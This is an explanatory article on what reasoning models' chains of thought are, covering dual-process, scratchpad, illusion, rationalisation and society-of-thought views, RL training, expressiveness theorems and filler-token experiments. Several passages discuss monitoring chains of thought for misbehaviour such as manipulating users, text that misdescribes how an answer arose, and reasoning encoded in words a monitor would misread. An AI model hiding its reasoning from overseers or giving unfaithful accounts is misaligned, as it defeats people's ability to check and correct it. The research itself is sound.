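# How researchers disagree about what reasoning language models are doing, and what that shows about the state of understanding

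## What a reasoning model is and how researchers picture it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a passage of text, often a long one, before it gives its answer. An ordinary language model usually follows one approach to a mathematics problem to the end. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reasoning model tends to try an approach, check the result, and go back and try another before answering.

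The extra writing makes answers to hard problems far more accurate, but researchers disagree about what it is. They have described it as slow deliberation, working memory, an imitation of thinking, a justification made up afterwards, and a debate the model has with itself. The disagreement matters in practice because developers want to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, and how well that works depends on how reliable the text is.

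### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and, through a long series of calculations, produces a probability for every token that could come next. One such run of the network is called a forward pass. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the end of the sequence. The network runs again on the longer sequence, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

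Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a formula. If $S_0$ is the user's question and $M$ is the network, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "put on the end of". During each pass the network also computes a great many intermediate numbers, its hidden states, which never appear as text. These do not add anything to what the next pass has to work with: it can recompute all of them from the tokens. (In practice software stores some of them to save time, but the stored copy contains nothing that the tokens would not regenerate.) The growing row of tokens is therefore the only thing that carries new information forward.

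A forward pass also has a fixed depth. Each layer of the network works on the output of the one below, and a hard question goes through no more layers than an easy one. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanics of multi-step reasoning, treats this depth as the main limit on what a model can work out without writing anything down. A model can still take some steps within a single pass. If it is asked about the mother of a song's singer, early layers may identify the singer and later layers may use that result to find the mother, without the model writing anything down in between.

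Take a small problem: a right triangle has legs of 5 and 12, and the question is its perimeter. A model might answer "30" at once, in which case all the work took place in hidden states. Or it might first write something like this:

> The hypotenuse is the square root of 5² + 12². That is 25 + 144 = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13. Wait, the question asks for the perimeter, not the hypotenuse. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

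By the time the network produces "13", its input includes the token "169", which was not there at the start. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought, though they disagree about whether it records anything like thinking.

### From a prompting trick to a training method

The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a handful of worked examples in front of a question and let the model continue the pattern, with no additional training. In one of their test questions, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers, but when the examples spelled out the steps, it wrote out steps of its own and reached the correct answer, 9. On GSM8K, a standard set of mathematics word problems, the method more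 than doubled the scores of the largest models, while small models gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues thought the written steps suggested how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open what it was computing.

Another 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced an even simpler version, in which the user asks the model to "think step by step". When OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison described it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of that trick.

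o1 differed because OpenAI had trained the habit in through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, while the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent writing before the answer. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method.

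The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with no training in reasoning and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result or code that must pass tests. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right, and another for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

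$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (Other terms in the method keep any single update small.) The calculation ignores the quality of the steps, so an attempt that reaches 30 through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through clear reasoning. The update also pushes the model towards the whole text of a correct attempt, including passages that did nothing to produce the answer.

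This was enough to produce long chains of thought. During training, the model's AIME score increased from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. It began to re-examine its earlier steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which the developers called an "aha moment".

That model was R1-Zero, an experiment. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek-AI first trained the model on thousands of example chains of thought in a conversational, human-sounding style. Because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek-AI also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the output easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A safety reward covered the whole response, including the chain of thought. So R1's prose is only partly a by-product of training for right answers, and DeepSeek-AI intended it to sound human.

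As of late 2026, reasoning models are mostly no longer a separate kind of product. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6.2 Astra, and a model may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Reasoning cannot be switched off in Claude Fable 5.2 either, although the model may skip the preliminary text when a request is simple, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*. These systems can solve problems far beyond those in school competitions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for an earlier model in the series, reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level mathematics, and said the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

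The trade outlet Forkast reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth and that its traces are much less legible than its predecessor's. A network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly within a single forward pass. If the report is right, more of the model's work could take place in hidden states and less in the written trace.

### What outsiders can read

Users of the leading commercial models do not see the chain of thought, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer summaries of it. Anthropic has a different model write the summary. Google's models generate full thoughts but output only a summary, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. All three companies charge for the full chain of thought.

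When OpenAI released o1, it explained why it would not show users the model's raw reasoning text. It hoped to monitor that text for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user, so it wanted to avoid training the model to make the text look acceptable. It did not want to show users text that had not been trained in this way. It also cited competitive advantage.

Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose chain of thought anyone could read. DeepSeek also released the model's weights. This makes R1 a natural choice for outside researchers, who can inspect its hidden states and alter its text. Much of the evidence about reasoning models is strictly about R1 and a few other open models.

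### What nearly everyone accepts

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized what researchers agree on in three points. First, models get more answers right when they write out text before answering. Second, this text, called a chain of thought, "isn't necessarily faithful", where faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes what caused the answer. Third, much of the text isn't useful and can be removed.

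Even severe critics grant the first point. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group wants other researchers to stop calling these texts "thinking", told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times".

The words "not necessarily" make the second point a modest one, since some chains could still be accurate, or could be accurate about most things and omit one. Levy and colleagues say without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation, which seems a stronger claim than a collection of failures can establish. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons "like a human would".

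One team removed about half the steps from open models' reasoning chains, and performance barely suffered. This doesn't show that the remaining steps were unnecessary. The researchers the magazine interviewed also acknowledged that unflattering results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest models.

Writing the text improves the answer, yet the text may misdescribe how the answer came about, and parts of it appear to do nothing. These three points are hard to fit together, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a unified theory of the mechanism. Researchers instead rely on several general views, which guide what they test and how they read the results.

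### Five views of the same text

The dual-process view describes what the model is doing in terms taken from psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement ("System 1") from slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). On this view, ordinary language models have only System 1, and training with checkable rewards has added something like System 2.

In the scratchpad view, the text's tokens serve as working memory, where the model stores intermediate results for use in later forward passes.

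A third group of researchers suspects that the ability does not extend very far. They think the model reproduces the appearance of reasoning and fails once problems grow complex enough. Their view takes its name from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple.

According to the rationalisation view, a model can reach an answer one way and describe a different way in its text, much as a person may find respectable reasons for a decision already made.

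The most recent of the five concerns how the text is organised. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that a single model simulates an exchange among several perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They argue that the questioning and disagreement among these perspectives help produce the better answers.

All five pictures fit the triangle solution as written. A dual-process reader would say that "Wait" marks where a slower check overruled a quick response that was about to stop at 13. In Kim and colleagues' picture, the same word is a second voice objecting to the first. In the scratchpad view, the important token is "169", which the network wrote in one pass and could use in a later one to get 13.

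A sceptic of the illusion school would point out that 5, 12, 13 is one of the most familiar right triangles in textbooks. The model's success may show only that it has seen this triangle many times, and the real test would be a problem that needs many more steps. Someone who favours the rationalisation view could argue from the same familiarity that the model perhaps had the answer, 30, as soon as it read the question, and wrote out the squares and the square root because a solution is supposed to include them.

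Because the views answer different questions, several could be true together. Text can serve as working memory and also read like an argument between colleagues. Other views are harder to combine. If the model had reached 30 before it wrote anything, it did not need "169" as working memory. An experimenter could change "169" to "196" partway through and let the model continue. A model that relies on the written number should go on to write 14 and a perimeter of 31. A model that still writes 13 and 30 may not have used the number, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it, and the text alone would not show which.

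## The dual-process view of fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic, the other slow and effortful. A common example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. Working through the problem gives the correct answer, five cents.

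Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a dual-process theory in 1974. Evans later separated heuristic processes, which pick out what seems relevant, from analytic processes, which use it to reach a judgement. In 1996 Steven Sloman contrasted an associative system, which relies on similarity to past experience, with a system that follows rules. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them widely known. Evans and Stanovich defended the general idea against its critics in 2013.

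Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Wim De Neys had volunteers judge logical arguments while a second task took up their working memory. The second task made no difference when the intuitive answer was also the logical one, but it made people less accurate when a believable conclusion conflicted with the logic. This is what one would expect if a slow process needs working memory to overrule a quick one.

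### From people to language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the theory directly in *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models. They say that ordinary language models such as GPT-4o give fast, heuristic answers, which are often good, but that these models lack the step-by-step analysis complex problems need. They say that reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do this analysis, and that phrases like "Hold on" mark places where the models check their work. They also cite the reasoning models' much higher scores in mathematics and coding.

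Some of the errors look human too. GPT-3 often gave the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in earlier research cited by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*.

The analogy also highlights a weakness of reasoning models. People move easily between quick and careful thinking, but according to Li and colleagues, these models have partly lost the ability to answer quickly. They may find the right solution early and then spend a long time verifying it. (Apple's puzzle experiments, covered in a later section, showed something similar on easy problems.) Researchers have responded with training penalties for long answers, routers that send each question to a suitable model, and a "System 1-2 switcher" that chooses between modes.

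Commercial developers have made the amount of reasoning adjustable, in some models from none to high. In some of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, the choice is partly automatic. The two-systems vocabulary gave this work a clear goal, although users who pay for tokens would have wanted shorter answers to easy questions anyway.

The boundary between the systems is less clear. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. Roitman reserves System 1 for models that give a decision in one or a few forward passes, such as a spam filter. So Li and colleagues class a model like GPT-4o as System 1, while Roitman classes it as System 2, and no experiment could show who is right.

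### Training a model to be quick or deliberate

Training models towards each style and seeing what changes can make the labels "fast" and "slow" more concrete. For *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts, each with a quick answer and a deliberate one. When asked whether fasting diets work, for example, the quick answer is that they obviously do because celebrities swear by them, while the deliberate answer discusses scientific evidence and individual health. An expert wrote one example for each shortcut, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of the answers.

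The deliberate answers were much longer, so the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths, to an average of 82 tokens for quick answers and 84 for deliberate ones. They then trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer one style or the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama under one of the two training methods.

| Test | Original model | Trained to be quick | Trained to be deliberate |
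|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Surprisingly, training on questions about diets and job interviews changed arithmetic scores. The commonsense results are weaker. Quick training never improved a commonsense score by more than 1.4 points, and the large fall on StrategyQA almost disappeared for Llama under the second training method.

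Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles, and accuracy changed steadily across the range. They take this as a sign that models can move smoothly along a spectrum. But gradually changing the training data would probably change behaviour gradually whether the model had one system or two. They also found that the deliberate models hedged more and were less confident in each token, which may partly reflect the cautious tone of their training answers. Neither Llama 3 8B nor Mistral 7B is a reasoning model, so the experiment shows that a deliberate style can help with arithmetic, but it doesn't show that reasoning models work by adopting one.

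### Whether there are two systems at all

Psychologists have their own doubts about the theory, several of which Ashton and Franklin (2022) summarise in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. On one common account, System 2 starts only when something seems wrong with System 1's answer. But noticing that something is wrong takes some analysis, so an analytic process must already be running. On another account, both systems always run in parallel, which seems wasteful when they agree. De Neys and Glumicic proposed a compromise in 2008, in which a shallow check runs constantly and a deeper stage starts only when the check finds a conflict.

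Ben Newell, David Lagnado and David Shanks point out that some tasks may take longer because they need more of the same kind of processing. Gideon Keren and Magda Osman question whether the theory is useful at all. John Bargh divided the term "automatic" into four features (a process can be unconscious, unintended, effortless or hard to stop) and argued that they can occur in any combination. If he is right, there is no reason to expect mental processes to fall into two neat groups.

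Even defenders of the theory would object to the way some AI researchers use it. Evans listed several common misreadings as fallacies, including the beliefs that System 1 causes errors while System 2 gives correct answers, and that a fast process must belong to System 1. Much of the case for calling reasoning models "System 2" rests on these two associations, because the models are slower and are right more often.

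"More processing, with no change in its kind" also describes well how a reasoning model works. The same layers with the same weights produce every token, whether the model answers the triangle problem from the previous section at once or writes out the squares first, and no separate component starts up when it writes "Wait".

Supporters can reasonably reply that the parallel is "functional rather than mechanistic", as Halimeh and colleagues put it. They compare the model's inputs and outputs, and don't claim that it has two systems inside it. A functional parallel can still be wrong, because it implies predictions about behaviour, and they tested two of these.

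The study tested 3,600 AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a website by itself. Each agent bought six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. Some saw one product already selected, a nudge that works on people largely through inertia. Others saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction, which a shopper has to read and consider. Dual-process theory suggests that reasoning should weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second.

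Reasoning weakened the effect of one nudge and slightly strengthened the effect of another. Agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% of the time with high reasoning. For the product with the best rating, the figure rose from 96% to 98%. Without any nudge, it was about 50% because of how the researchers balanced the products.

This is a success for the functional version, since the researchers derived both predictions from the theory. However, the drop for preselected products came mainly from the companies' larger models, and the rise for top-rated products came mainly from the smaller ones. The rise also has a simpler explanation. The agents had no instructions about which products to prefer, so a good customer rating was a sensible reason to choose one, and a model that reads more carefully should use it more often. The functional version also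 describes only inputs and outputs, so it cannot explain what training changed inside the model to produce the slower behaviour.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If reasoning models have something like a System 2, reinforcement learning may have created it, or the base model may already have reasoned this way but too rarely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question "fundamental and unresolved".

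Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested it by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

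Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

The base models' correct answers were probably not guesses. The researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. For 24 of 25 such questions from GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model's correct solutions were often long and included passages of reflection, so the model was already reflecting before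 reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. This suggests that training selected from what the base model could already write, but they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its chains of thought, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The researchers limit their conclusion to current training methods and leave open whether longer training would change it.

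In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the hidden states of reasoning models into 5 to 15 recurring types of step. For each type, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's hidden states, made the base model take that kind of step. This technique is called steering.

They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. Whenever the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden states determine which type of step should come next, and the corresponding direction steers the base model.

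For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model, although it steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered about 11%. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

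The average combines different results for small and large models. On the two sets of harder mathematics problems, the hybrid recovered at least 80% of the improvement for the two smallest models but only about 50 to 60% for the two largest, so a good part of what larger models gain remains unexplained. The hybrid also relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines when to steer, and the researchers fitted the steering directions to that model's choices. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may reflect a weakness in their method. DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to classify, because its developers used both example chains of thought and reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, a model with a similar mixture, behaved more like the distilled ones.

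Still, if the "when" account is roughly right, training does not install a second system. The closest equivalent in psychology to what training adds may be De Neys and Glumicic's shallow check, which determines whether more thought is needed.

### Later evidence for new abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 is a misleading test of whether a model has learned anything new. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts right. If its true success rate is one in eight, it is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem cannot raise the score. But that training can make the model's solutions less varied, which can make it fail on other problems.

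Their own training run followed this pattern. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, accuracy on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This result is the best evidence here against a strict ceiling, though 256 failures do not prove that the base model could never have succeeded.

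Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model never produced. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem has twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. Whether this looks like a new ability or a more reliable old one depends on whether one looks at whole problems or single steps.

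Two papers from November 2026 found that reinforcement learning changes little inside the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that it altered the model's output probabilities but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that trained models stay so close to their base models that a simple linear approximation often predicts their behaviour well. They also suggest how to reconcile the conflicting results. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves, but after long training the model starts to forget how to solve easier ones. In mathematics, where base models are already strong, this forgetting can hide the gains. On unfamiliar kinds of task there is less to forget, so the gains are easier to see.

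This explanation fits most of the findings, but researchers have not tested it on models like GPT-6 Astra, where it matters most. Yue, Venhoff, Chen and their colleagues all used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers do not have access to GPT-6 Astra's base model, so they cannot give it 256 attempts at the problems the finished model has helped solve.

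## The scratchpad view of text as working memory

In 2021, language models could write short computer programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. They also struggled to add long numbers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that both failures arose at least partly because the model had to finish the whole calculation in one forward pass, with its fixed number of layers.

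They kept the network's architecture and trained models to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7, writes down a 6 and a carry of 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, which gives 86. The model can look back at the carry, so it does not have to keep every partial result in its hidden states. Writing a number down also turns it into an exact symbol, which should stop small errors from building up.

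Models trained on numbers of up to eight digits failed completely on nine and ten digits without a scratchpad, but models with one did better the larger they were. The scratchpad also raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 32% to 51%, and at predicting the output of simple artificial programs from 20% to 41.5%. But the method needed many examples. When trained on only 374 realistic programming problems, the scratchpad model scored 5%, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly.

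*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls the scratchpad a "persistent working memory" and warns that it can become hard to use reliably as it grows. But Nye and colleagues chose the steps that their models learned to write. A reasoning model trained with rewards for right answers has no such template, though in the scratchpad view its text still serves as working memory.

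### Why one forward pass is not enough

Some calculations are easy to divide among many workers. To count the red cars in a long line of traffic, each person can take a section, and someone adds up the totals. Other calculations are harder to divide. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups. The natural way to find where the ball ends up is to follow the instructions in order, because where each one moves the ball depends on where the previous one left it.

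Nearly all current language models use a network called a transformer, which is very good at the first kind of work. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A layer can use what lower layers have computed at any earlier token, but never what higher layers have computed. Results therefore move only upwards through the network, and once a result reaches the top layer, there are no more layers to process it.

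Writing the result down as a token solves this problem. The next forward pass takes in the token at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. In the triangle problem from the first section, computing "169" might take most of the network's layers, but once it is written down, the model can start taking its square root from the first layer.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing. They compared it with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. One of their main results is

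$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n))$$

where $n$ is the length of the input. The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve if it writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering. So a transformer needs to write roughly one token for each step of the machine. Together with upper limits on what such transformers can do, this gives the following picture.

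| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit highly parallel computation (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log *n* | Little more than this |
| About *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as tracking the ball |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

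In the proof, each token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. The full contents of the tape never appear in the text. To find the symbol at a given position on the tape, the transformer searches back for the last token that recorded a write there.

The result requires the precision of the transformer's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the total length. Each attention head (the part of a layer that looks back at earlier tokens) must give equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others. A token cannot attend to itself, and each layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole. The upper limits hold without the conditions on attention and normalisation. The claim that a transformer cannot track the ball without writing also depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about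 TC⁰.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem about Boolean circuits, which combine bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. It shows that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can, as long as $T$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit might flip its first input and then check whether the flipped bit and the second input are both 1. Given 0 and 1, the transformer would write 1 for the flipped bit and then 1 for the answer.

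In this theorem, the number of layers and the numerical precision stay constant, while the size of the hidden states grows with the logarithm of the input length. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, and the proof stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers that encode each token's position. Without writing intermediate tokens, a transformer with constant precision cannot determine whether an arbitrarily long row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

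Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. On a version of the cups problem, models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement did far better, even with few layers. The extra information they saw during training might have explained the improvement, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. Those models did worse, which suggests that the improvement came from reading the results back in.

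These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that training may not find them. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) similarly separates what an architecture can compute from what a trained model has learned. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish whether a given model needed its text for a given question, because a large network may have enough layers to solve a particular short problem in one pass. And the text in the proofs consists of bits and tape movements, which look nothing like a real chain of thought.

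The limits on a single pass are more informative about real models, because they apply however a network got its weights. But they assume a fixed depth, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which lets a model run some layers repeatedly. If so, the limits would apply to it less directly.

### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues ask what the written text is if it is not an explanation. They describe a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand, so someone looking in from outside could easily misread the board.

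In the formula $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, the board is $S_k$ and the ten seconds of thought are $M$. Computer scientists use "state" for the information a process needs to continue from where it left off, so Levy and colleagues call their account State over Tokens. They think "scratchpad" is slightly misleading because a person's scratchpad supplements their memory, whereas the text is all that carries the model's work from one pass to the next.

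Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, which count things such as the ways to arrange matching pairs of brackets. Each one depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A simple function reads the numbers so far and adds the next one to the list. Once the list is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the function computes

$$(1 \times 14) + (1 \times 5) + (2 \times 2) + (5 \times 1) + (14 \times 1) = 42$$

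and writes 42. It needed every number on the list, but the list contains none of the multiplications. A different function could compute two numbers in each pass and write only the second, in which case the list would be just 1, 5, 42. State can leave out a lot of the work and still be good enough to continue from.

The function could also use a code. Suppose it subtracts 10 from every number it reads and adds 10 to every number it writes. The list is now 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the next number is 52. At the end the function subtracts 10 and reports 42, as before, but anyone who read the numbers literally would misunderstand every step. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be the model's code for something else.

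The example shows that state can be incomplete or misleading, but not that a real model's text is. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the tokens are both the transformer's working memory and a full record of the Turing machine's steps, so text can sometimes be both. Encoding and decoding a private code also takes up some of the network's limited depth. A later section covers experiments that swap or corrupt the written steps to test whether models ignore the ordinary meaning of their text.

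### Are the tokens the only memory?

Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of information between passes. This is correct in one sense, because a model can recompute all its hidden states from the tokens.

But a finished calculation can be useful even if it adds no information. The expression 17 × 24 already determines the number 408, but it is easier to continue from 408. While a model processes earlier tokens, it computes many results that it never writes, and later passes can read them from the stored hidden states (the key-value cache). Levy and colleagues allow for this in a note in the blog version of their paper. They say that to match a real model more closely, the person should reread the board from the beginning in each interval and try to predict every word, which would reconstruct the thinking behind the text.

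This makes the memory wipe much less drastic. The person still forgets everything, but gets back what they worked out while reading the earlier words. Boman avoids the confusion by treating the sequence of tokens as a separate store from the "work state", which includes the hidden states and the cache.

To test whether models use these unwritten results, researchers can give them text with no content, such as a row of dots. If the dots improve the models' answers, the text itself cannot be holding the intermediate results.

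### What models do with filler tokens

In Wei and colleagues' original chain-of-thought experiments, a model did no better when it wrote dots before answering than when it answered immediately. Other researchers found that dots didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) wanted to know whether transformers were incapable of using such filler tokens or just had not learned to.

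"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports experiments in which a tiny transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, was trained to solve puzzles with or without a row of dots before its answer. In the first puzzle, 3SUM, the model must say whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With lists of 12 items, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them it was right 66% of the time, close to chance, despite five times as many passes through the training data. In the second puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts matching pairs in a list but learns only at the end how the digits were scrambled. Dots raised the best score from 79% to 94%.

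The dots helped only after special training. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half wrote out the sums of pairs of items, which the model could calculate independently of each other. The dots did not help when Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, or when the written examples used steps that depended on earlier steps, as human reasoning usually does.

The theory explains why dots are a poor substitute for words. Each dot gives the network another place to calculate, but because all dots are the same, a dot cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Dots therefore allow more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

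They expected that language models of the time would not benefit from filler, but some later models do benefit, without any special training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, put spaces, full stops and other filler just before the word "Answer:" in prompts for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and larger ones generally gained less. With more than about a thousand filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

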